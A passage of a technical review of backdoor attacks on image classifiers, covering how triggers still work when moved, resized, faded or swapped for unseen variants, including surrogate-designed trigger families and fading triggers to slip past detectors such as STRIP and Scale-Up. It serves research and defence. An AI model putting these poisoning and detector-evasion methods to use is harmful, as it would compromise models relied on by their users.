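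Their remedy is to train a network whose backdoor responds to the original patch and little else. At each step, the program searches for the most effective pattern that overlaps only slightly with the patch, then trains the network to give the correct label despite that pattern. TrojAI's non-working triggers and the borrowed triggers of Nguyen and Tran use the same idea, but here a search finds the patterns that the backdoor should ignore. A simpler version, which penalised patterns according to their distance from the patch, worked on traffic signs but failed on CIFAR-10, where none of the effective patterns found for the trained network were close to the original patch.

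The version that worked gives a real counterpart to the two imaginary sign classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary backdoored network had an ASR of 97.4% with the training trigger and the restricted one had 93.7%, so they would score about the same on an exact-trigger test. When Ya and colleagues searched both networks for other effective patterns, only 42% of those they found for the ordinary network overlapped substantially with the original patch, compared with 100% for the restricted one. A different search method gave 10% and 100%. The gap was much smaller on traffic signs, because 87% of the ordinary network's effective patterns were already close to the patch.

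The restriction reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.7% to 78.3%, a drop that would reveal the backdoor in a deployed model. Ya and colleagues consider this acceptable for a network that exists only to test explanation methods, but a method that does well on such an unusual network may not do well on normal ones.

The correction changed the ranking very little. With the restricted networks, LIME came first on both datasets, followed by a method that covers parts of the picture and then feature ablation. The ordinary backdoored networks had already produced that order once the researchers fixed errors in how the original benchmark computed its scores. Those fixes alone moved LIME on CIFAR-10 from an average rank of 6.25 to first place.

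## Tests that move, resize or fade the trigger

The simplest step beyond an exact-trigger test is to keep the attacker's pattern but change its position, size or visibility. Apps and cameras also make such changes to real triggers.

### A shift of two or three pixels

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, planted a BadNets backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers. The trigger was a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. The ASR was 100% with the square in its original place, but fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels in the 32-pixel-wide test images.

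They then put the square back and changed only the brightness of its grey pixels, originally 128 on a 0–255 scale. The ASR fell sharply when the pixels were darker but did not fall when they were brighter.

This backdoor was probably more rigid than one planted through a poisoned dataset, because of when the square was added. Developers usually crop training pictures at random by a few pixels so that the network doesn't depend on exact positions. Li and colleagues added the square after cropping, so it covered the same pixels in every poisoned picture. If a developer received pictures that already contained the square, cropping them would shift its position during training.

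The sensitivity to position suggests a defence. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't move it, but can transform the whole picture before classifying it. Li and colleagues tried mirroring the picture. They also tried shrinking it by a few pixels and placing it at a random position on a black background. If the user applies a transformation V, the attacker needs a high ASR on V(T(x)) instead of T(x).

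The table's first two rows give results for one of the two architectures tested. The label-consistent attack is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues.

| Attack | Picture unchanged | Picture mirrored | Picture shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Label-consistent | 95.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% |
| BadNets, poison transformed at random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Label-consistent, poison transformed at random | 86.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

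Mirroring doesn't affect the label-consistent attack because its trigger is symmetrical. Mirroring lowered the BadNets network's clean accuracy by about one percentage point, and shrinking lowered it by about four.

The last two rows show how an attacker can get round the defence. Li and colleagues mirrored and shrank the poisoned pictures at random during training, and the defence stopped working. But they drew V from the same set of transformations in training and in testing. The 100% in the third row is therefore for mirrored and slightly shrunken triggers like those the network was trained on, and it doesn't show that the backdoor would still work after a rotation or a change of colour.

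### Triggers in front of a camera

Photographing a printed picture changes the trigger's position, size, angle and colour at once. Li and colleagues printed some triggered test pictures and photographed them from near and far, along with a few pictures unlike anything in CIFAR-10. In every example they show, the network trained with random transformations output the attacker's label, "deer", and the ordinary backdoored network output the correct label. They report no ASR for these photographs, so it is unclear how often the attack would work.

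Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, measured the effect of each distortion separately. They took a published backdoored network that recognises 2,622 people and altered its square trigger digitally. The unaltered trigger had an ASR of 89%. Shrinking it lowered the ASR much more than enlarging it did, while rotation had about the same effect in either direction and sharpening had almost none. Increasing the trigger's contrast or opacity, or moving it towards the centre of the picture, raised the ASR.

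When the trigger shifted sideways, the ASR peaked again at every multiple of eight pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suspect JPEG compression, which processes a picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels. A tester who tried only shifts of 8 and 16 pixels would therefore overestimate how well the backdoor tolerates movement. The researchers also held physical triggers in front of a live camera, and the results agreed with the digital ones.

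Everyday objects can also serve as triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger and colleagues tested seven of them on face recognition and found that an object's position mattered a great deal, because the model relies on certain facial features. Pasquini and Böhme also found that the trigger's overlap with the face affected the attack success rate. Moving a trigger can therefore change both its position in the picture and what it covers.

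Rotation can itself be the trigger. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned a traffic-sign dataset by rotating some pictures 16 degrees and giving them the target label. They rotated the other pictures by random angles of up to 10 degrees and kept the correct labels, so that the network would learn to ignore small tilts. Pictures rotated by 16 degrees had an ASR of 99.97%. The rate was lower at other angles, but some, especially those near 16 degrees, still activated the backdoor fairly often. The network also gave the target label to photographs of real signs taken at the chosen angle. A test that rotates pictures to see whether another trigger still works would itself activate this backdoor.

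### Position in sound, text and images

How much a trigger's position matters depends partly on the network's architecture. Many networks compute, for each feature k, a number a_k(p) at every position p in the input. If the next layer receives these numbers in order, it can learn that a feature counts only in one place. Some networks instead use global average pooling, which replaces the numbers for each feature with their mean over all N positions:

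g_k = (1/N) · Σ a_k(p)

Moving a trigger should hardly change this mean, so a backdoor that works in one position might work in all. Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, tested this with a short high-pitched tone in recordings of spoken words, a five-word phrase in film reviews and a small random pattern in CIFAR-10 pictures. They built each network with and without averaging, trained it with the trigger in one of three positions and tested it in all three. They ran every experiment ten times.

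The idea worked well in only one setting. In the larger of two speech networks, the tone worked only in its training position unless the network used averaging, which allowed the tone to work at the beginning, middle or end. The smaller network with averaging couldn't learn the backdoor at all when it had to distinguish thirty words, even when the tone stayed in the same position.

One of the text networks detected telling phrases anywhere in the review, so the trigger's position made no difference with or without averaging. In another, averaging made the three positions almost equally effective, but the ASR never exceeded 65%. Without averaging, that network responded readily to a trigger phrase at the start of a review, wherever the phrase had been in training, and less readily to one elsewhere.

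For images, the attack success rate reached 90% only when the trigger stayed in its training position. When the position changed, averaging raised the rate to 33% in three cases and made little difference in the rest. Koffas and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers of a deep image network discard the spatial information that averaging needs.

A data vendor who doesn't know the buyer's architecture therefore can't be sure how far the trigger can move and still work, and a tester can't find out by testing a different network.

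### The grid of training and test intensities

The studies so far mostly train with one version of the trigger and vary it at test time. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, varied both. They define a trigger's intensity as the size of the change it makes to the picture, and fill in a grid whose cells are

G(i, j) = ASR(f_i, T_j)

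Here f_i is a network trained with the trigger at intensity i, and T_j is the same trigger at intensity j. Exact-trigger tests cover only the diagonal, where i = j.

In the most detailed grid, the trigger is a white square in the corner of a handwritten digit from MNIST, and its intensity is its opacity α. Each pixel under the square becomes

(1 − α) · original + α · white

At α = 0 the square is invisible, and at α = 1 it covers the digit completely. Lin and colleagues used 21 opacities from 0 to 1 in both training and testing, for a total of 441 cells. Sixteen of them are enough to show the pattern:

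| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.2% | 24.7% | 35.5% |
| 0.2 | 63.6% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 43.5% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 9.8% | 10.0% | 76.8% | 99.9% |

A failed attack scores about 10% here, probably because the researchers didn't exclude test pictures of the target class.

The network trained at opacity 0.2 responds to every stronger square and to many at opacity 0.1. The network trained at 1.0 has an ASR of 99.9% with the solid square, 76.8% with a half-transparent one and chance level at 0.2. The backdoor therefore generalises mainly from weaker training triggers to stronger test triggers. The network trained at 0.1 didn't learn the rule properly because the square was too faint.

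Exact-trigger tests would rank these networks in the wrong order for an attacker who can't control how clearly the trigger shows. The network trained at 1.0 scores 99.9% and the one trained at 0.2 scores 93.5%, although the second network's backdoor works over a much wider range.

In a simplified account of the asymmetry, the network computes a score that rises with the trigger's opacity and gives the attacker's answer once the score passes a threshold. Training on a faint square requires a low threshold, which any stronger square will also pass, while training on a solid square allows a high threshold that a faint square can't reach. Lin and colleagues found that the neurons involved in the backdoor became more active as the test trigger grew stronger, which gives this account some support. The account also fits a result from Li and colleagues, whose grey square still worked when brighter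 than in training but not when darker.

### Seven attacks and their exceptions

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison for seven attacks, in 13 configurations. "Intensity" means something different in each attack, so its steps can't be compared across attacks.

| Attack | Triggers | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White square | Opacity |
| BadNets | Bomb, flower and Pokémon patches | Width |
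| Blended | Cartoon cat or noise over the whole picture | Opacity |
| SIG | Wave pattern | Strength of the wave |
| BppAttack | Reduced number of colours | Colour depth |
| Compress | JPEG compression | Picture quality |
| WaNet | Slight warping | Amount of warping |
| Styled | Three photo filters | Mix of filtered and original picture |

The asymmetry appeared in most of these configurations and datasets, and also in object detection and text classification. In a small physical test, the researchers used stickers and translucent pink plastic sheets as triggers for networks trained on digital ones. The attacks worked when the physical trigger was stronger than the one in training and failed when it was weaker. Like Li and colleagues' test with printed pictures, this one provides examples rather than a measured rate.

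The clearest exception is size. On photographs of faces, a network trained with a bomb patch 8 pixels wide had an ASR of 98.9% when the patch was 18 pixels wide, but 34.1% when it was 24 pixels wide, barely above the nearly 30% of a failed attack on this dataset. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to patches of very different sizes overlapping too little. Raising the opacity makes the same pattern stronger, whereas enlarging a patch spreads its details over different pixels. With WaNet, the ASR rose and fell periodically as the warping increased, because the distortion is periodic.

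The results also depended on the architecture. Lin and colleagues planted the square in eight kinds of network at full opacity and tested it at 0.2 opacity. Seven had an ASR of 10% or 11%, while the eighth, SimpleViT, had 70.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to SimpleViT's much larger size, but one large network isn't enough to confirm that. The exact-trigger test didn't reveal this difference, because all eight networks had an ASR above 99.9% on it.

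### Training with two opacities at once

An attacker who expects the trigger's strength to vary can include more than one strength in the poison. Lin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding the square to 10% of the training pictures, half at opacity 0.1 and half at a higher opacity. They then tested each network at ten opacities from 0.1 to 1.0 and recorded the lowest ASR.

When the trigger was trained at a single opacity of 0.4 or more, the worst-case ASR never exceeded 10.61%, which is chance level. Training with both 0.7 and 0.1 raised it to 92.77%. In their abstract, Lin and colleagues attribute this figure to the pair 1.0 and 0.1, but their detailed results list 66.98% for that pair, which is still a large gain.

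Part of the gain comes from the comparison itself. The worst case for every mixed network was the test at opacity 0.1, which was also one of its training opacities. The other networks were trained only on triggers with higher opacities.

The ASR at a given opacity doesn't depend only on whether the network was trained at that opacity, however. A network trained only at 0.1 had an ASR of 11.6% at 0.1, so the faint square was apparently too hard to learn without the stronger one. The network trained at 0.7 and 0.1 also had an ASR above 98% at every opacity in between, though none of those had been in the poisoned data.

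### Fading the trigger past a detector

A mismatch between training and test triggers can also help an attacker avoid detection. Some detectors check each input to a deployed model and give it a suspicion score s. Researchers usually summarise their performance by the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of triggered inputs that the detector catches against the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm varies. The area under it equals the probability that some TrojAI leaderboards use, here for inputs instead of models:

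AUC = Pr[ s(triggered) > s(clean) ] + ½ · Pr[ s(triggered) = s(clean) ]

Pairing each of 100 triggered pictures with each of 100 clean ones gives 10,000 pairs. An AUC of 0.96 means the triggered picture gets the higher score in about 9,600 of them, if there are no ties. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Lin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the square at full opacity and tested two detectors, Scale-Up and STRIP. Both alter an input and check whether the network's answer stays the same. Scale-Up multiplies the input's pixel values by several factors, while STRIP blends the input with other pictures. Both rely on a strong trigger overriding everything else in the picture.

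| Opacity at test time | ASR | AUC of Scale-Up | AUC of STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.65% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 91.62% | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Fading the square lowered the ASR by eight percentage points and left Scale-Up not much better than guessing. Most of the drop in Scale-Up's AUC must come from pictures on which the attack succeeded, because the backdoor stopped working on only about 8% of the pictures, and guessing on all of those would have lowered the AUC from 0.96 to about 0.92. The ASR is reported to two decimals but is less certain than that, since the main CIFAR-10 grid gives 97.0% for the same two opacities.

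Weak triggers in training can hide poisoned examples from someone who inspects the data. Spectral Signature, a method for finding such examples, caught 98.6% of them when the trigger square had an opacity of 0.9 and 12.8% at an opacity of 0.4. The network trained with the 0.4-opacity square still had an attack success rate of 96.5% when the researchers tested it with a solid square.

A model trained with a fainter trigger may be easier to identify as backdoored, though. FeatureRE, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the network itself, on average flagged networks trained at opacities up to 0.5 and missed those trained at 0.6 or more. Dataset buyers and model buyers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which opacity is more dangerous.

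### One trigger along a chosen axis

In each of these tests, researchers start with a trigger they already know and change it in a way they have chosen. This is useful when the change corresponds to something real, such as distance from a camera or the strength of compression. The tests also give direct evidence that a backdoor's ASR with the training trigger does not reliably predict its ASR with altered versions.

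Even after a tester chooses which trigger property to vary, testing only a few values can mislead. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues poisoned a dataset with three versions of a patch: 10 pixels wide at full opacity, 10 pixels wide at opacity 0.1, and 3 pixels wide at full opacity. At full opacity, the attack success rate was above 97% for every width from 3 to 10 pixels. For a 10-pixel-wide patch at opacity 0.3, it was 27.8%, even though the poisoned data included that width at both a higher and a lower opacity. A tester who varied only the width would have missed this weakness.

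Testing more combinations of width and opacity would find such gaps, but every combination would still contain the same picture. The 441 cells of the MNIST grid likewise all use a white square in one corner, so they don't show how those networks would respond to a grey circle or to a white square in the opposite corner.

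## Triggers the model never saw in training

The tests described so far move or fade the white square used in training, so they can't show how a backdoor responds to a pattern that was never in the poisoned data. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that response in *Lilith*. They trained networks on datasets poisoned with a single trigger, then tested the networks with a family of triggers that had not appeared in training.

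In earlier hidden-trigger attacks, as *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes them, the trigger is absent from the poisoned examples and appears only at test time. But the attacker picks the trigger in advance and fits the poisoned examples to it. In *Silent Killer*, Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) explain that the attacker alters pictures of the target class until they lie close to triggered pictures in feature space. They add that this works badly on networks trained from scratch, and cite attack success rates of 3.5% to 5.0% for three CIFAR-10 networks.

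Earlier work also gave evidence that a backdoor can respond to more than its training trigger. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks using 3×3-pixel patterns, then searched each network for other 3×3 patterns that produced the target class. They found a continuous range of working patterns, many with a higher ASR than the original. A network trained on a small checkerboard also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to some patterns in between. When they ran the same search for the nine classes that were not the target, the patterns averaged an ASR below 5.8%, compared with more than 94.3% for the target class. The patterns therefore worked because of the backdoor, not because of a general weakness in the network.

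Qiao and colleagues needed the poisoned network itself for their search. The attacker in *Lilith* never sees it.

### One trigger in training, many at test time

Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who can only poison the training data and doesn't know the victim's architecture, loss function or training schedule. The attacker uses a surrogate model with a different architecture, trained on separate data. *Narcissus* (2022) had already shown that an attacker this limited can design a strong trigger. Its surrogate was trained without any of the victim's training data, and its clean-label attack had a success rate of 85.88% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.21% for the best earlier one.

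The attack has two stages, both run on the surrogate. First, the attacker designs the training trigger, which Feng and colleagues call the anchor. It has to be hard to see and has to bring triggered pictures close together in the surrogate's feature space, well inside the target class's region. Only the anchor goes into the poisoned data. The attacker then looks for variants of it that land in the same part of the surrogate's feature space, and these variants form the trigger family. A user who found and filtered out one variant would still be exposed to the rest. The first stage took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor and the second a few seconds, so computing power is unlikely to limit an attacker.

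Nguyen and Tran also used a different trigger for every picture, but they trained the trigger generator together with the classifier, whereas the victim's training here involves only the anchor. The test also differs from the intensity grids of Lin and colleagues, which vary the strength of one pattern, and from *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision Language Models from Domain Shift* (2025), which changes the kind of pictures and text between training and testing.

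### Family ASR and the generalization gap

Let ASR_A be the ordinary ASR, measured with the training trigger A. For the family, the tester draws a variant θ from a distribution Q that excludes A, adds it to the test pictures with the function T_θ, and averages the ASR over many draws:

ASR_F = average over θ from Q of Pr[ f(T_θ(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The trigger generalization gap is the loss from one to the other, set to zero if the family does better:

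gap = max(0, ASR_A − ASR_F)

Feng and colleagues also report the spread, the standard deviation of the ASR across variants. Suppose a training trigger has an ASR of 98% and five variants have 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 60%. The family ASR is 90% and the gap is 8 points. Both numbers would be the same if all five variants had 90%, so they don't show that one variant works much less well than the others. The spread distinguishes the two cases, since it is 15 points in the first and 0 in the second.

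A small gap doesn't by itself mean a backdoor is dangerous. If the training trigger has an ASR of 20% and the family has 19%, the gap is only one point, but the attack usually fails either way. An attacker could exceed the family ASR by using only the variants that work best, but one who can't query the victim model has no way to find out which those are.

The more serious difficulty is that the definition of Q excludes only the training trigger, so a family of patterns that each differ from it by one barely visible pixel would count as unseen. Readers can't judge generalization from the family ASR without knowing how different the variants are. Feng and colleagues limit how visible each variant may be and encourage variety among them, but they don't report how far the variants lie from the training trigger or how many they tested.

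### Margin and reach

*Lilith* gives a geometric explanation for why a variant of the training trigger can work. If a tester adds the same trigger to many pictures, the network maps each triggered picture to a point in feature space, and the points form a cloud. Each variant has its own cloud, as does the training trigger. If a variant's cloud lies close enough to the centre of the training trigger's cloud, the network should give pictures with either trigger the same label.

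To make "close enough" precise, take these quantities:

- γ, the margin, is the target class's lead over the next-best class at the centre of the training trigger's cloud.
- L is a limit on how fast any class score can change per unit of distance in that neighbourhood.
- a is the distance between the centre of the variant's cloud and the centre of the training trigger's cloud.
- r is the radius of a ball around the variant's own centre that holds a share 1 − δ of its points.

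The variant's reach is ρ = a + r. By the triangle inequality, at least a share 1 − δ of its points lie within ρ of the training trigger's centre. On the way from that centre to such a point, the target class's score can fall by at most Lρ and a rival's can rise by at most Lρ, so the lead that remains is at least γ − 2Lρ. It is positive whenever

ζ = 2Lρ / γ < 1

If L = 1, γ = 4 and δ = 5%, a variant with a reach of 1.8 has ζ = 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. The target class keeps a lead of at least 0.4 on 95% of pictures, so the variant's ASR is at least 95%. With a reach of 2.2, ζ is 4.4 / 4 = 1.1 and the lower limit on the lead is −0.4, so success is no longer guaranteed. The variant may still work, because L describes the worst case, in which the target's score falls and the rival's rises as fast as possible. The scores may well change more slowly, or in a direction that doesn't reduce the lead.

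A variant's reach depends on both the position and the width of its cloud. A variant centred 1.2 units from the training trigger's centre with a radius of 0.6 has a reach of 1.8 and passes, while one with that same centre as the trigger but a radius of 2.2 does not.

For a whole family, the guarantee is an average:

ASR_F ≥ average over θ from Q of (1 − δ) · [1 if ζ < 1, otherwise 0]

If four in five variants pass, with δ = 5% for each, the family ASR is at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. If all of them pass, it is at least 95%, so the gap is at most 5 percentage points.

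Feng and colleagues derive a second result for variants that stay near the training trigger. If changing the trigger moves no picture by more than d in feature space, the centre of the cloud moves by at most d and its radius grows by at most 2d. The reach is therefore at most r_A + 3d, where r_A is the radius of the training trigger's cloud. In the example, the reach must stay below γ / 2L = 2, so if r_A is 1.2, d must be less than about 0.27. This result covers only small changes, and Feng and colleagues call it conservative. Larger changes require checking each variant's cloud directly.

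### From the surrogate to the victim

All of this assumes that someone can measure γ, L and ρ in the victim model. The attacker has only the surrogate, and needs a few assumptions to infer the victim's values from it.

Two of the assumptions are mild, at least locally. The class scores must not change abruptly near the clouds, and for the result about nearby variants, a small change to the trigger must produce a small change in the features. It is less obvious that training on the poison makes the victim's cloud for the training trigger compact and gives it a positive margin. Feng and colleagues treat this as something a successful attack must achieve, not as an automatic result of poisoning. The high ASR of their training triggers suggests that it usually happened.

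Most depends on the assumption they call bounded transfer. It states that a variant's ζ in the victim exceeds its ζ in the surrogate by no more than some fixed amount κ:

ζ_victim ≤ ζ_surrogate + κ

The attacker can rely on any variant whose ζ in the surrogate is below 1 − κ. If κ is 0.3, a variant with a surrogate value of 0.6 is safe for the attacker, because its value in the victim is at most 0.9. A variant with a surrogate value of 0.8 looks safe in the surrogate, but its value in the victim could be as high as 1.1. If κ is 1 or more, screening on the surrogate guarantees nothing. The attacker can't measure κ without access to the victim. Feng and colleagues describe the assumption as an abstraction, not a universal guarantee.

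Results from another attack suggest that transfer can vary a great deal. Lederer and colleagues designed triggers and clean-label poison on one CIFAR-10 architecture and used them against another:

| Surrogate | Victim: ResNet18 | Victim: VGG11 | Victim: MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | – | 81.6% | 90.9% |
| VGG11 | 77.0% | – | 95.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 32.4% | 77.5% | – |

Poison made with ResNet18 worked on MobileNetV2 in 90.9% of cases, but poison made with MobileNetV2 worked on ResNet18 in 32.4%. An attacker who didn't know the victim's architecture couldn't tell which rate to expect. The comparison with *Lilith* is loose, because clean-label poisoning is harder and these figures are success rates, not values of κ. Still, I expect that even if κ is small for one pair of networks, it will be large for another.

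*Lilith* offers only indirect evidence on this point. The attack worked on every victim architecture tested, which it presumably wouldn't have done if transfer had failed. But Feng and colleagues don't say which surrogate architecture they used for these tests, so we can't tell how similar it was to the victims. They also don't report any values of ζ, though they could have, since they had both the surrogates and the victims. L is also simple to define for the features just before a network's final layer. If that layer is linear, as it usually is, L is the length of its longest weight vector. The theory explains how they designed the attack, but without these values the experiments don't test the inequality.

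### Results on five datasets

The main experiment covers five datasets, five victim architectures and three poisoning rates, for a total of 75 combinations. Three of the architectures are convolutional networks. The other two, ViT and SimpleViT, are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of everyday pictures, TinyImageNet has 200, SVHN consists of house numbers, and ImageNet-1K is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the family ASR at a poisoning rate of 1% and, in brackets, the generalization gap in points.

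| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG13-BN | ViT | SimpleViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% (2.4) | 99.8% (0.0) | 98.6% (1.0) | 95.0% (2.3) | 95.2% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.1% (3.1) | 97.7% (0.5) | 95.5% (1.7) | 93.0% (3.4) | 92.9% (2.5) |
| TinyImageNet | 98.9% (0.8) | 99.4% (0.4) | 99.1% (0.8) | 94.9% (0.4) | 93.3% (3.5) |
| SVHN | 98.1% (0.4) | 99.5% (0.4) | 99.8% (0.2) | 97.5% (1.2) | 94.0% (1.8) |
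| ImageNet-1K | 99.8% (0.2) | 99.9% (0.1) | 99.5% (0.4) | 97.0% (1.9) | 97.0% (1.2) |

The family ASR ranged from 92.9% to 99.9%. It was at least 90.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and at least 94.3% at 5%. The largest gap in any of the 75 combinations was 5.4 points, for ResNet-18 on SVHN at the lowest rate. Transformers were slightly harder to attack than convolutional networks.

The variants also behaved much alike. In the default setting (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 1% poison), the spread across triggers was 1.7 points, and the largest spread in any setting was 4.7. These figures don't measure how much the results would change if somebody repeated the training. A few odd results suggest that they would change a little. On SVHN, for instance, the family ASR for ViT was 97.5% at 1% poison but only 94.3% at 5%.

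The backdoor also lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary inputs. At 1% poison, they scored between 0.4 and 4.5 points below a clean network, with the largest loss in convolutional networks on TinyImageNet. Anyone who had trained a clean network for comparison would notice a drop of four points, but the buyers described earlier rarely have one.

Feng and colleagues then compared *Lilith* with older attacks, including BadNets, *Narcissus* and Nguyen and Tran's attack. They trained a network with each attack's usual trigger and tested it on an unseen family of triggers made with the same transformations and visibility limit. Most of the older attacks worked well with their own trigger, but their effectiveness fell more than *Lilith*'s on the unseen family.

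I'm not sure how much to make of this comparison. *Lilith* uses a training trigger designed to have a family of variants, and the variants were chosen because they resemble it in feature space. The older triggers weren't designed this way, and Feng and colleagues don't say whether they screened the variants for the older attacks in the same way. If they didn't, the comparison partly reflects the screening, which makes a large difference.

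*Lilith* is a preprint from July 2026. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

### Which variants work

The most informative experiment in the paper keeps one poisoned network, the default one, and changes how the tester picks the variants.

A trigger in *Lilith* is a list of numbers, and the attacker lets it vary only in certain directions, which together form a subspace. Feng and colleagues generated variants of the training trigger in five ways. First, they trained a small generator network to propose variants whose features match those of the training trigger. Second, they made random changes within the subspace without screening them. Third, they kept only the random changes whose features passed a check on the surrogate. Fourth, they chose variants within the subspace using a Sobol sequence, a standard method for spreading sample points evenly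 over a region. Fifth, they changed the trigger in directions outside the subspace.

| Source of the variants | Family ASR | Spread (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned generator | 97.1% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Random, within the subspace | 75.0% | 9.9 | 24.5 |
| Random, filtered by features | 93.5% | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Sobol, within the subspace | 91.4% | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Outside the subspace | 10.1% | 0.1 | 89.4 |

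The training trigger itself scored 99.5% on this network. An exact-trigger test would give only that figure, whichever row describes the triggers the attacker later uses.

Filtering random variants by their features raised the ASR from 75.0% to 93.5%, so the generator isn't essential. Feng and colleagues conclude that a variant has to be aligned with the training trigger, meaning close to it in feature space. The filtered result is good evidence for this, because they chose the variants using the surrogate model, and the variants then worked better on a victim model that the filter had never used.

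The Sobol row is harder to explain, because its ASR is 16 points higher than that of the random variants. Both sets came from within the subspace, and the paper describes the only restriction on the Sobol variants as "bounded sampling", with no check of their features. A Sobol sequence only covers a region more evenly than random sampling does, so if both methods had sampled the same region, their averages and spreads should have been similar. The spreads also differ, at 1.6 and 9.9 points. The most likely explanation is that the Sobol variants stayed closer to the training trigger, but Feng and colleagues don't discuss the difference or give the distances.

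This matters for the paper's conclusion because closeness alone would then account for most of the improvement over random sampling. Filtering by features gained 18.5 points, and Sobol sampling gained 16.4 without any filter. Given the paper's result about nearby variants, we would expect small enough changes to work. Plotting each variant's ASR against its distance from the training trigger, and against its ζ, would help considerably in separating the two explanations.

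In the bottom row, changing the trigger in directions outside the subspace made the backdoor fail almost completely, so the network has learned to respond to patterns from a neighbourhood that the attacker laid out around the training trigger, not to unfamiliar patterns in general. Nothing in *Lilith* suggests that a backdoor planted with one of these triggers would respond to a yellow square, for example, and this result makes it seem unlikely. Feng and colleagues say that their analysis explains why these variants fail, but strictly it can't, because a ζ above 1 doesn't prove failure. They also don't report how large the changes outside the subspace were, and a large change in any direction might have made the backdoor fail.

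Feng and colleagues call 10.1% chance level, but their definition of the score leaves out pictures of the target class, so a failed attack should score close to zero. As in the MNIST opacity grid, the test may have counted those pictures anyway. If so, the other figures in the table are slightly too high. The 75.0% for random variants would become about 72%, and the 97.1% for the generator about 97%. This wouldn't affect the conclusions, but it does make the scores harder to compare with those in other papers.

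### What the family does to a clean network

Feng and colleagues designed their triggers to push pictures towards the target class in a surrogate model. Different networks trained on similar pictures often share weaknesses, so such a trigger may have the same effect in an unpoisoned victim model. If so, part of the family ASR is not due to the backdoor.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, measured how large this part can be. They call a trigger positive if it moves a clean network's output towards the target class, and neutral if it has no effect on that output. They made positive triggers on one clean CIFAR-10 network and tested them on another, before and after poisoning 1% of the training data. They used a BadNets patch as the neutral trigger.

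| Network | Positive trigger | BadNets patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.82% | 0.52% |
| Poisoned | 99.91% | 99.87% |

The patch and the positive trigger have almost the same success rate on the poisoned networks, but poisoning accounts for nearly all of the patch's success and only about 25 of the positive trigger's 100 percentage points. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the surrogate's architecture. The attack success rate on the clean network ranged from 41% to 76%, and poisoning added 34 points on average.

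*Lilith* reports no results for its family of triggers on clean networks. The appendix contains only proofs, and the experiments test the triggers on poisoned networks. Feng and colleagues compared every poisoned network with a clean one to measure the loss of accuracy, so testing the triggers on the clean networks too would have taken little effort. Huang and colleagues ran this check, as did Lederer and colleagues.

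The missing number might be lower than Huang and colleagues' figure, because they compute a new trigger for each picture, which is a much stronger method than adding one pattern to every picture, as *Lilith* does. But it might also be higher, because their test with different surrogates allowed no pixel to change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, while the triggers in *Lilith* have an average maximum change of about 27 steps. Feng and colleagues still describe the *Lilith* triggers as visually subtle.

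Single patterns of this size can disturb a clean network. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, added one regular wave pattern, known as a Fourier pattern, to every picture. With a well-chosen frequency, it changed about 40% of an unpoisoned network's answers at a strength of 10 steps and about 70% at 20 steps. The random variants in *Lilith* also come from Fourier patterns, so one can't treat them as neutral, the way one can treat a small patch in the corner. But this result doesn't supply the missing figure, because Tsuzuku and Sato counted every changed answer, whichever class it changed to, while an ASR counts only changes to the target class.

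Some evidence in *Lilith* suggests that the poison contributes. In all 25 pairings of dataset and architecture, the family ASR was higher at 5% poison than at 0.5%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 92.8% to 100%. If the triggers worked entirely without the backdoor, more poison shouldn't have helped. But the family ASR was already at least 90.0% at the lowest rate tested, and the trend can't be extended to zero poison with any confidence. The variants outside the subspace failed, which shows that not every disturbance produces the target label. But those variants weren't designed to lead towards the target class, so their failure doesn't settle whether the triggers depend on the backdoor.

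The claim that a backdoor generalises to unseen triggers depends on whether the backdoor causes the errors, although the cause makes no difference to someone whose model misreads a picture. If this family of triggers had a 2% success rate on clean networks, the claim would hold for triggers of this kind. If the rate were 60%, most of the apparent generalisation would be a weakness the model already had, and removing the backdoor would not fix it.

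### Detection and repair

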